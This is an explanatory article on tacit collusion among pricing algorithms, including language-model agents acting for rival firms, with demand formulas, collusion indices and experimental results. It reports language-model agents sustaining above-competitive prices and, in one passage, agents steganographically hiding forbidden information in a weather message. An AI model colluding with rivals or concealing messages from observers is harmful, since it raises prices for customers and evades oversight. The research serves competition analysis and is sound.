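# Tacit collusion among language-model agents that serve different principals

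## What tacit collusion is and how it is measured

Tacit collusion occurs when competing sellers keep their prices above the competitive level by reacting to each other's conduct, without making an agreement or exchanging messages. Economists have long studied it among human managers, mostly in markets with few sellers. The subject has widened because firms now let software set prices, and some of that software runs on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

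*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each let OpenAI's GPT-4 set its price. Each model had a plain-English instruction to maximise long-run profit. Neither instruction mentioned cooperation, and the models could communicate only through the prices they posted. Both prices settled well above the competitive level, so customers paid more. Under the wording that most emphasised long-run profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a single owner of both could have earned.

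### Who acts for whom, and how rivals coordinate

Each shop is a principal, a firm or user that an agent acts for. A pricing agent is a language model that receives a goal, market data and its own notes each period and returns a price. It matters that the two agents serve different principals, because a common price would be ordinary management if one chain owned both shops. Between rivals, the same price moves money from customers to both firms and causes some customers to stop buying.

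The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) describes collusion as coordination or agreement among competitors to raise profits. Collusion is explicit when competitors communicate to agree on prices, quantities or market shares. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK competition authority, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. In tacit collusion, sellers make no such agreement. Each works out that its own best price depends on how the others will respond, and prices accordingly.

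Language-model agents can also collude covertly by hiding meaning in messages that look harmless, a technique called steganography. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information hid it in a message about the weather. Because the agents communicate, this is closer to explicit than to tacit collusion, but an observer who misses the hidden message would see only high prices and ordinary conversation. The difference between explicit and tacit collusion matters legally because competition law generally covers agreements but not mere mutual adjustment.

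### A high price is not yet collusion

A supra-competitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever its cause. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learning, an older kind of program that learns by trial and error which action earns the most in each situation. The paper reserves the word collusion for high prices that rest on a reward-punishment strategy, in which a firm keeps its price high while its rivals do and cuts it for a time after a rival undercuts. Without such a strategy, a high price may simply be an error that makes the seller miss a chance to earn more.

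In a 2008 simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs chose how much to produce and held output back, which raised prices. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output fell even further when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory of past play. A program without memory cannot punish rivals, so those high prices look more like a failure to learn than collusion. Revenue-management software, which hotels and airlines have used for decades, can have a related problem. If its demand estimates leave out competitors, it may underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away.

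In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that a broad class of learning programs end up near the competitive price in the market described below. These programs learn to drop any price that has almost always done worse than some alternative. When programs settle far from the competitive price, Nisan and Zerah interpret this as either a serious lack of optimisation or some form of long-term cooperation, but one cannot tell which from the price level alone.

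The literature uses the term more loosely than this. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any supra-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. So a paper that reports "collusion" may have shown a working threat of retaliation or only measured high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law.

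### The standard test market

To measure high prices one needs to know the competitive price, and in a real market an outsider seldom does. Researchers therefore build artificial markets in which they know demand and costs exactly. The usual choice, which Nisan and Zerah call the standard benchmark in this field, is repeated price competition with logit demand. In every period all firms post prices at the same moment, customers divide themselves among the firms by a fixed formula, and each firm collects its profit:

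$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}, \qquad \pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of firms, $p_i$ is firm $i$'s price, and $q_i$ is the share of all potential customers who buy from firm $i$. Quality, $a$, is what the product is worth to buyers before they pay for it, and $a_0$ is the value of buying nothing, called the outside option. The cost of supplying one more unit is $c$, and $\pi_i$ is the firm's profit for the period. Differentiation, $\mu$, measures how different the products seem to buyers. The numerator is the attractiveness of firm $i$'s offer, and the denominator is the total attractiveness of all the firms' offers and of buying nothing.

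When $\mu$ is close to zero, the products are near-perfect substitutes, so a tiny price gap moves almost every customer and competition pushes the price down to cost. With a larger $\mu$, some customers stay with a more expensive seller, which gives each firm a little market power and keeps even the competitive price above cost.

Calvano and colleagues set the usual parameter values for two firms: quality 2, outside option 0, cost 1 and differentiation 0.25. Fish and colleagues used the same values with language models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, also kept them but raised the number of firms to four.

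The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which no firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone. It follows from a short calculation. A firm that raises its price by a small amount earns that amount more from each of its $q$ customers. It also loses customers at the rate $q(1-q)/\mu$, and each lost customer was worth $p-c$. Gain and loss balance when

$$p - c = \frac{\mu}{1-q}$$

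With four identical firms the solution is a price of 1.33. Each firm serves 24.6% of potential customers and earns 0.0815 per period. (The margin checks out: 0.25 divided by 0.754 is 0.33.)

The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. A single owner who raised all four prices together would lose only the customers who stopped buying, because those who switched among the four products would still be paying the same owner. The total share $4q$ therefore replaces $q$ in the formula, the denominator shrinks to 0.237, and the margin grows to 1.05. The monopoly price is 2.05, each firm serves 19.1% of potential customers, and profit per firm is 0.2011, about two and a half times the competitive profit. The share of people who buy nothing rises from under 2% to almost 24%. The monopoly price is finite only because people can choose to buy nothing. As Nisan and Zerah point out, without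 this outside option total demand would never shrink, and joint profit would grow with the price without limit.

The number of firms matters when comparing experiments. With two firms, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The gap is wider with four firms, and they gain more by raising prices to the monopoly level. Each also has a stronger incentive to undercut the others. Lee calculates that if one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. Firms therefore would not keep to the monopoly price in a single period, but over many periods the prospect of how rivals will respond can keep them there.

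### The collusion index and the price index

Raw profits mean little across markets of different sizes, so Calvano and colleagues placed them on a common scale. They called the result the average profit gain; Lee calls it the collusion index. It is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms capture:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Tacit collusion can be measured by where the average profit per firm, $\bar{\pi}$, falls on a scale from 0, the competitive profit $\pi^N$, to 1, the monopoly profit $\pi^M$.

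Suppose that all four firms in Lee's market settle at a price of 1.70. Under the demand formula, each firm gets 23.2% of potential customers and earns a profit of 0.1627. The index is then (0.1627 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or 0.68, even though the price is only about halfway from 1.33 to 2.05. The first increases above the competitive price add the most profit because few customers leave the market at first, and the profit curve flattens as it nears its peak.

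Past the peak, profit falls again, and there the collusion index misleads. Four firms that all charge 2.37 earn almost exactly what they would earn at 1.70, so their index is also 0.68. At about 2.71 it is back to zero, the same value as under full competition, although customers are paying twice the competitive price and four in five have given up buying. Lee therefore reports a price index as well, which puts the average price $\bar{p}$ on the same kind of scale:

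$$\Delta^p = \frac{\bar{p} - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

where $p^N$ is the competitive price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. The table applies the demand formula to six cases in which all four firms charge the same price.

| Price of all four firms | Share who buy nothing | Profit per firm | Collusion index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 2% | 0.0815 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 7% | 0.163 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
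| 2.05 (monopoly) | 24% | 0.2011 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.37 | 52% | 0.163 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| 2.71 | 81% | 0.081 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| 3.00 | 93% | 0.034 | −0.40 | 2.31 |

Lee observed the outcome in the last row in four of the twenty markets filled with copies of a small Gemini model from Google. The price stayed at 3.00, where every copy had opened. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each firm earned less than half of the competitive profit. A negative collusion index can therefore mean either that prices are below the competitive level or that they are so high that firms earn less than the competitive profit, and only the price index distinguishes the two. Lee also categorizes each run, and counts it as overpriced when the average price is more than 0.3 above the monopoly price.

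Small positive values can also occur without coordination. Calvano and colleagues let their programs choose only from a list of fifteen prices, which did not include the exact competitive price. Two firms charging the nearest listed price above it would score about 0.12 without coordinating. Averages over many runs can also mislead. In several of Lee's settings, some runs ended near monopoly profit and others near competitive profit, so the mean did not describe any actual run.

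### What a pricing agent receives and returns

A language model has no profit function inside it in the way that a Q-learning program does. Its objective comes from text, and the rest of its behaviour depends on what data it sees and what it can remember. In the design of Fish and colleagues, which Lee and others have adapted, the model receives a fresh prompt in every period with the following contents:

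- the goal, in everyday language: to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run";
- basic facts, chiefly the cost per unit and some text that discourages prices above a ceiling;
- the history of the last 100 periods, with every firm's price but only the agent's own sales and profit;
- the agent's own notes from the period before, in two parts, plans and insights;
- instructions on how to answer.

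The model first writes its reasoning (its chain of thought), then new plans and insights, and finally a price. The simulation collects every agent's price, computes sales and profits from the demand formula, adds them to the history, and starts the next period. One run lasts 300 periods.

The notes matter because each call to the model is a separate computation that retains nothing from the last one. The agent keeps a conclusion about its rival only if it has written it down or can work it out again from the price history. Lee's version is tighter, with a history of 20 periods and at most 40 words each for plan and insight. Even a one-sentence plan, carried from period to period, can be a pricing strategy. One sample plan in Lee's template is to hold at 2.10 and match any rival that drops below 2.00.

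The agents never see the demand formula, so they have to infer from experience how customers respond to price. Fish and colleagues do not tell them that the competitor is a machine, let alone the same model. The researchers also vary the currency unit at random, so a price of 1.50 in one run may be 15 in another. They do this because a language model, unlike a Q-learning program, might behave differently when only the scale of the numbers changes.

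Commercial systems need not follow this template. Bichler and colleagues note that vendors already offer blueprints for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock and pricing systems and can prepare price changes for a human operator to approve. Calling a language model for every price is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper design that calls the model only every 25 or 50 periods. The model reads a summary of past results and returns a set of probabilities, from which the system draws the prices until the next call. Against copies of themselves, these cheaper agents moved towards the competitive price, while agents that read the raw price history and posted one price per period could keep prices high. Inspecting only the instruction and the model's name would therefore miss part of what determines the price.

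## Why rival objectives can still lead to high prices

An agent that sets prices for one firm has no reason to help that firm's rivals, yet high prices can benefit them all. Competing firms disagree about how to divide the profit in a market, but each can earn more when the total is larger. In the four-firm market described above, the firms together earn 0.326 per period at the competitive price and 0.804 at the monopoly price. The extra 0.478 comes from customers. An agent can therefore make its principal richer by cooperating with rivals, whereas in a contest over a fixed sum, such as poker, cooperating would give away the principal's money.

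The firms' interests still conflict, because a firm that undercuts its rivals earns more in that period at their expense. Tacit collusion therefore requires a reason for an agent that wants the most for its own principal to forgo that profit.

### The threat of a price war

The usual explanation is that rivals would retaliate against a price cut. Suppose all four firms follow the same rule: charge 2.05 as long as everyone has done so, and charge the competitive price of 1.33 forever once anyone has charged less. Economists call this rule grim trigger. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) use it in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to predict how language-model agents will behave, and credit it to Friedman (1971).

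Whether the rule holds depends on the discount factor $\delta$, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm that keeps to the monopoly price earns $\pi^M$ in every period. A firm that undercuts earns a larger profit $\pi^D$ once and the competitive profit $\pi^N$ from then on. Staying loyal to the high price pays if

$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}$$

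Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

To put numbers in, one needs the best undercut. The margin formula from the competitive price still applies, because the firm is again choosing its best price while the others stand still. With three rivals at 2.05 the answer is a price of about 1.60, which wins 59% of potential customers and earns 0.353. The threshold is then (0.353 − 0.201) / (0.353 − 0.0815), or 0.56. (In the model of Keppo and colleagues a firm that cheats can only switch to the competitive price. That restriction would put the threshold here at 0.36, which understates the temptation.)

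A threshold of 0.56 is easy to meet. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 would gain 0.152 once by undercutting, then lose 0.120 in every later period. Those losses are worth 2.27 to it today, about fifteen times the gain. Even two periods of punishment at the competitive price of 1.33 would make undercutting unprofitable for this firm. The threat is credible because when everyone else charges 1.33, no firm can do better than charge 1.33 too.

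A firm's patience also depends on how long a period lasts. If software resets prices every day and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, its daily discount factor is above 0.999. Impatience is therefore unlikely to prevent collusion among most firms that reprice often.

The argument works only if the sellers do not know how many periods the game will last, so Keppo and colleagues assume that they do not. If everyone knew that period 300 was the last, no later punishment could deter undercutting in that period. Nothing would then deter undercutting in period 299 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

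### Less patience, poorer information and more firms

Every firm has to meet the condition, so the least patient one limits the price they can sustain. Suppose three firms have a discount factor of 0.95 and the fourth has 0.40. They cannot hold a price of 2.05, because the fourth would undercut it, but they can hold a lower one. Keppo and colleagues prove in their two-seller model that the threshold rises with the target price, and it does so in the four-firm market too. At a target of 1.70 the threshold is only 0.33, so the impatient firm would not undercut, and all four still capture 68% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. A firm with a discount factor of zero would undercut any shared price above 1.33. A language-model agent's patience depends partly on how its prompt words the goal, since that wording affects how much weight the agent gives the long run.

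A threat also works only if somebody notices the cheating. Stigler (1964) argued that policing a collusive agreement is a problem of information. If one firm in the four-firm market secretly cuts its price to 1.60, each other firm's share of customers drops from 19% to 10%. That drop reveals the cheating when demand is steady, but it may be due to chance when demand fluctuates. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this with a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds and loses 20 may have been unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000 at the same odds should suspect the die.

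Keppo and colleagues put this into the formula by assuming that rivals detect an undercut only with some probability, here written $d$:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^M+d\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

With $d=1$ this is the earlier condition. In the four-firm market the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.72 if rivals notice half of all undercuts, and to 0.84 if they notice a quarter. A firm's temptation to cheat depends on what its rivals can see, so taking price data away from one agent makes the others more tempted to undercut that agent.

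The formula assumes that firms never mistake a bad month for cheating. If they can, permanent punishment is dangerous to the firms themselves, because an accident will eventually trigger it. They then do better with price wars that are long enough to deter cheating and short enough to recover from, although some of these will start when nobody has cheated.

Adding firms makes everything harder. The table applies both formulas to the standard demand system, with all firms aiming for the monopoly price.

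| Firms | Competitive profit | Monopoly profit | Profit from best undercut | Threshold if rivals see every price | Threshold if they notice half of undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.337 | 0.412 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.250 | 0.374 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.201 | 0.353 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.343 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

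As more rivals join, each firm's share of the monopoly profit shrinks quickly, but the profit from undercutting barely falls because the firm that cheats takes customers from more rivals. In theory, ten patient firms that see each other's prices could still collude, although Stigler treated it as a fact that collusion is impossible among many firms. In practice, each would also have to watch nine rivals, and all ten would have to settle on one price.

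Real cartels do not behave quite as the theory predicts either. Bernheim and Madsen (2014), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, point out that cartel members do cheat, apparently on purpose, and that the others often don't punish it even when they detect it. In the simple version above, nobody cheats, because the punishment would be certain.

### Settling on a price without talking

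Firms can use the threshold to work out which prices they could sustain, but not which one to choose. At a discount factor of 0.95, four firms can sustain any common price from 1.33 to 2.05, so each would still have to guess which one the others have in mind.

A focal price is one that stands out to all sellers, so each expects the others to choose it. It may be a round number, last period's price or the price at which everyone opened. A focal price is not necessarily a good one. The Gemini copies that stayed at 3.00 in Lee's market had coordinated on a bad price.

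Identical firms can most obviously coordinate on an equal price. Firms that differ have more to disagree about, since a firm with lower costs would usually prefer a lower common price. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the literature, questions whether price signals can settle such a disagreement, though they may serve as rudimentary communication in simpler cases. On this view, tacit collusion is most likely where sellers are alike. Two copies of one language model are alike in an unusual way, because both would probably select the same price as the natural choice.

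### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without a threat of punishment even when sellers optimise. Calvano and colleagues' narrow definition of collusion assumes that, without such a threat, high prices come from sellers failing to optimise.

In the basic market, two sellers with no costs choose prices from a grid between 0 and 1. Total demand is fixed. The cheaper seller serves all of it, and the sellers split it if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is therefore 1, while the competitive price is at most two grid steps, or 0.02 on a grid of a hundred prices.

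The seller that enters first runs a no-regret learning algorithm. Such a program may do badly at first, but over many rounds its average profit is at least as good, up to a vanishing error, as what the best single fixed price would have earned in hindsight. If $x_t$ is its price in round $t$, $y_t$ the rival's price and $u$ its profit, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x,y_t) - r(T), \qquad \frac{r(T)}{T}\to 0$$

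Suppose the second seller ignores its rival and draws a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. The learning algorithm then wins the sale at a price of $x$ with probability $1-x$ and earns $x(1-x)$ on average. This is highest at $x=1/2$, so the algorithm learns to charge about one half and earns about 0.25. The random seller undercuts it in half of the rounds, at an average price of one quarter, and earns about 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, in a market where competition would have pushed the price almost to zero.

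The second seller can earn more than it would from random pricing. By the theorem, if it earns at least as much as random pricing would have earned, by any method, prices stay above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price however fine the grid is. The first seller, the learner, also gains. To earn an average of $c$ per round, the second seller must have charged at least $c/2$ in a sizable share of the rounds. The learner could have charged $c/2$ in every round and made some of those sales, and the no-regret guarantee means that it did at least about as well as that. The fractions in the proof are tiny, but when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best fixed distribution of prices numerically, the average price was about 0.74 of the monopoly price on a fine grid.

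There is also an equilibrium if the first seller's algorithm has a stronger property, low calibrated regret. Calibrated regret (also called swap regret) is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price, every time it posted it, with the best alternative to that price. Against such a learner, a suitable fixed distribution of prices is as good for the second seller, up to a vanishing error, as any algorithm it could have chosen. The learner cannot gain by switching algorithms either. Both sellers are therefore optimising, even though the second seller cannot carry out a threat because its price distribution is fixed.

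The second seller could take the whole market for a while by charging 0.49 every time. But the learner would then find that 0.48 sells, and if the two kept undercutting each other, the price would fall to the bottom. If the second seller doesn't join in the undercutting, the learner has a reason to keep its price high. The learner's habit of following prices down could be called a punishment, even though nobody designed it as one. That seems to me a fair use of the word, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues are careful to speak of threats that an algorithm "explicitly" encodes. But a ban on threats would still let a program like the learner through.

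The result requires the two sellers to behave differently. If both keep their calibrated regret low, prices fall to the competitive level, as earlier proofs had shown. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues add that in their basic market the same happens when both sellers use common no-regret methods that almost never pick a price with a clearly worse record than another. Their model also fixes total demand, so high prices never drive customers out of the market. They extend the result to a smoother demand formula, but only where customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

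Language models are not guaranteed to have low regret, so the theorem does not automatically apply to pricing agents that use them. The cheaper agents that Bichler and colleagues tested do resemble the second seller, because they do not react to anyone between calls to the model. Those agents competed when paired with copies of themselves, but the theorem is about what happens when such an agent faces a rival that keeps learning.

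### Two sellers that rely on the same model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) drops even the assumption that individual sellers learn. Two competing sellers ask the same pre-trained model whether to set a high or low price, and both follow its advice. The table gives a seller's profit when $r$, the parameter for how profitable high prices are, is 1.5.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
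|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does. But both sellers would earn more if they both charged the high price than if they both charged the low one.

The model's propensity, $\theta$, is the probability that it is in a high-price mode in a given round, and both sellers face the same mode. Its output fidelity, $\rho$, is the probability that a recommendation matches the mode. At a fidelity of 1, the two sellers always receive the same advice, and at 0.5 the advice is random. Fidelity rises when a firm reduces the randomness in the model's output, as firms tend to do when they want reproducible prices, and falls when sellers override the advice.

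From time to time the provider retrains the model on data from both sellers. The propensity rises if sellers who received high recommendations earned more on average than those who received low ones, and falls if they earned less.

With a propensity of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.85, a seller told to charge the high price earns 2.62 on average, because its rival has usually been told the same. A seller told to charge the low price earns 2.38, because its rival is usually charging the low price too. Retraining therefore pushes the model towards high prices, even though either seller would have earned 0.5 more in any round by charging the low price. At a fidelity of 0.7, the two sellers receive different advice more often. The averages become 2.37 for high recommendations and 2.63 for low ones, and retraining pushes the model towards low prices.

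The change of direction happens at a critical fidelity:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2-r}{r}}\right)$$

For $r=1.5$ the threshold fidelity is 0.789. Below it, the propensity falls to zero from any starting point, and the market ends up competitive. Above it, the starting propensity determines which of two stable outcomes the market reaches. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts below 0.154 drifts down to low prices, and one that starts above 0.154 moves to 0.846. The propensity stops short of 1 because, when nearly all advice is high, the rare seller told to charge low meets a high-priced rival and earns 3.5, which makes low recommendations look good again. Both sellers then charge the high price in 61% of rounds, and the remaining low prices would make the pattern harder for an authority to spot.

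These results are for retraining on very large batches of data. With small batches, chance can move a model across the dividing line. Cao and Hu simulated twenty runs for each batch size, all with a fidelity of 0.85 and a starting propensity of 0.5. With retraining after every round, 15% of runs ended at high prices. The share rose to 70% with batches of 4 rounds, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64. Since providers release major updates only every 6 to 12 months, Cao and Hu expect real batches to be large.

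They also expect real models to start on the side of the line that leads to high prices, because business writing has many examples of profitable coordinated pricing. They cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated about 98% of the time when a game was framed as a real business situation, but 37% when the same rules applied to an imaginary world. This result is suggestive, but cooperating in a framed game is different from recommending a high price to a shopkeeper.

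The weakest part of the theory is the shared mode. Two sellers who query a model separately start separate computations. If the randomness in the two were independent, a seller with a high recommendation would be no more likely than any other seller to face a high-priced rival. High recommendations would then always earn less, by 0.5 in the example, and retraining would always lower prices. So the theory requires something that varies from round to round and moves both recommendations together, such as market news that both sellers put in their prompts. The retraining step is also a strong assumption. Cao and Hu argue that providers collect user data by default and could infer success from whether sellers keep following the advice, but this is much less direct than training a model on pricing profits.

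Cao and Hu (2026) stress in the June revision of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* that using different AI providers, adding noise to recommendations or following them less closely all push the market towards competition. They acknowledge that they cover only two sellers, who ask for advice without supplying any price history. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, using a separate model in which firms set individual prices for customers based on predictions. In this model, the more closely the firms' predictions agree, the worse off consumers are.

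### Results that would count against each account

If threats hold prices up, rivals should respond to an undercut by lowering their own prices for long enough to wipe out the gain. An experimenter can test this by lowering one agent's price for a single period and then handing control back. If the rivals do not react, or if the firm that undercut them still ends up ahead, threats do not explain those agents' high prices. The test needs many repetitions because one unpunished cut proves little, given what Bernheim and Madsen report about human cartels. Prices should also fall when agents care only about the current period or cannot see what rivals charge.

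In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models wrote pricing rules for a market in which human participants had done the same. Most of the models settled on a high starting price and a form of tit-for-tat, a rule that starts out cooperative and then matches each rival move. The more advanced models reached higher prices than most of the human groups, while an older Llama model priced below the human baseline. Written rules are useful evidence because researchers can read the retaliation in them directly. But two tit-for-tat rules that both start high will stay high without ever retaliating, so researchers would still need to test them against a rule that undercuts to learn whether the threat of retaliation matters.

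An experimenter could test whether the theorem of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues explains what language models do by replacing one of two agents with a fixed distribution of prices. On the threat account, the other agent no longer has a reason to hold back and should choose the best price against that distribution. On the no-threat account, the fixed distribution is enough to produce high prices, provided that it is profitable and the remaining agent learns well. If the remaining agent instead keeps cutting its price below its own best reply, it is not the kind of learner that the theorem describes. The experimenter could also check whether at least one seller has substantial calibrated regret where prices are high, because two sellers without it would have ended up at the competitive price.

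The shared-model theory predicts that replacing one of two identical models with an unrelated one lowers prices, even if the new model is equally patient and sees the same data. The threat account does not directly predict this drop, although two different models might also be less likely to arrive at the same focal price. A more specific test would query two copies separately about many markets, without any price history, and repeat each question several times. If their answers do not rise and fall together across markets, retraining has no shared mode to reinforce.

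Testing the loop itself would take longer, since someone would have to retrain a model repeatedly on pooled sales data and track its recommendations. Fish and colleagues used one fixed version of GPT-4 for all 300 periods, so retraining did not raise prices in their runs, and the runs are not evidence for or against the loop.

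## Earlier pricing algorithms, in simulation and in real markets

Economists ran some of these tests on simpler pricing programs years before anyone ran them on language models. The debate started in 2020, when Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs compete in the standard test market. The programs started with no information about the market and came to charge far more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the others, a short price war followed. Economists still disagree about whether that price war was a punishment for the undercutting.

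### How a Q-learning program sets a price

A Q-learning program consists of a table of numbers and a rule for updating them. In the main experiment, two firms choose from fifteen prices that run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each row of the table stands for a pair of prices the firms could have charged last period, so there are 225 rows. Each column stands for a price the program could charge now. The number in row $s$ and column $p$, written $Q(s,p)$, estimates the total discounted profit from charging $p$ after the price pair $s$ and then always choosing the price with the highest estimate.

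These estimates start out as rough guesses. After each period, the program corrects only the cell that it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\delta$ is the discount factor (0.95) and $\alpha$ is the learning rate (0.15). Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the highest value in the row for $s'$ is 5.20. The cell's new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

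The program also sometimes picks a price at random to find out what other prices would earn. The probability of a random pick after $t$ periods is $e^{-\beta t}$, where $\beta$ is 0.000004 in the main setting. The program still picks at random two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and 2% of the time after a million. Over a whole run, random picks alone visit each of the table's 3,375 cells about 20 times.

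### High prices and a forced undercut

Calvano and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They treated a run as finished once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. In the main setting, the average collusion index was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Two firms with very different costs still reached 0.71. The programs did worst when a firm entered and left the market at random, but the index was still only a little below 0.60.

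The index fell when the programs put less weight on future profits, roughly as the theory of threats predicts. With a discount factor of 0.35, it dropped to 0.16, barely more than the 0.12 that the coarse price list alone could produce. Programs without memory, which cannot respond when a rival undercuts them, also priced close to the competitive level.

Once a pair had settled, the researchers ran the one-period undercutting test described earlier, forcing one program to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. The rival cut its own price in the next period. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival's price fell to about 1.54, still above the competitive price of 1.47. Both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the undercutting firm 3–4% of its discounted profit.

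Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. After a small forced cut, both programs first set prices even lower than the forced price. This was their answer to the objection that prices were just drifting back to a resting point, since the further drop would be odd for simple drift but makes sense as punishment.

### High prices from too little experimentation

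Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel showed in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that strategies with no effective deterrent can produce the same price pattern. They allowed only two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price, so that they could check every possible pair of strategies.

In their counterexample, firms A and B both charge the low price only after a period in which A alone was low. If A is forced to undercut once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. A loses money from this if its discount factor is above 0.27. This looks like deterrence, but A never reacts when B undercuts. B therefore charges the high price only because it has missed a more profitable strategy, since always charging the low price would earn it 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

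Den Boer and colleagues also simulated Q-learning in this two-price market. About 43% of runs ended with strategies that included a punishment and were best replies to each other. Yet both firms charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing must have had another cause.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest imperfect exploration as a possible source of apparent collusion. In their study of battery operation, programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. A program that experiments too little may never learn that undercutting is profitable, so it keeps its price high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports this explanation theoretically, deriving conditions under which Q-learning programs lock in at high prices once experimentation ends, for any number of firms and any finite price list. *Algorithmic Pricing and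 Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites an analysis in which programs that experimented enough did not collude.

If an algorithm sets a high price by mistake, a more sophisticated competitor should be able to profit from it. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms did exploit the seemingly collusive ones. If this explanation is right, better software could lower prices.

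Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the learning rule. An ordinary Q-learning program learns only about the price it has just charged. In their "synchronous" version, the program also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, and updates its estimates for all of them at once. Prices then fell to the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that these programs valued only current-period profit. Such programs have no reason to collude, so the experiment shows how high prices can arise by mistake, but not whether programs that also value future profit can collude on purpose. A real seller would also need a good estimate of demand to calculate what the other prices would have earned.

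### The reply, and a new audit

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that Asker and co-authors' programs explored in a different way. Those programs started with profit estimates that were far too high. Each price a program tried earned less than estimated, so the program lowered that estimate and moved on to another price, until its estimates matched actual profits. The programs in the 2020 experiments explored at random, and Calzolari and colleagues maintain that such programs learn genuinely collusive strategies. In the 2023 version, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, collusion is genuine if a reward-punishment strategy sustains it, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable undercut.

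In a robustness check for their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues started their programs with very high estimates and switched off random experimentation. These programs came close to full monopoly profit, so a collusion index near 1 can come from the kind of learning that the same economists later linked to spurious collusion.

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published the most thorough check so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched learning off and tested what each pair had learned. They measured outcomes with the price index, not the profit-based collusion index.

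| Test on the frozen programs | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to undercut for one period | Rival cuts its price in 99% of pairs; both return to their earlier pattern in 98%; the undercut loses money in 92% |
| Force one program to raise its price to the monopoly level | Rival cuts its price in 94% of pairs, to about 1.51 on average |
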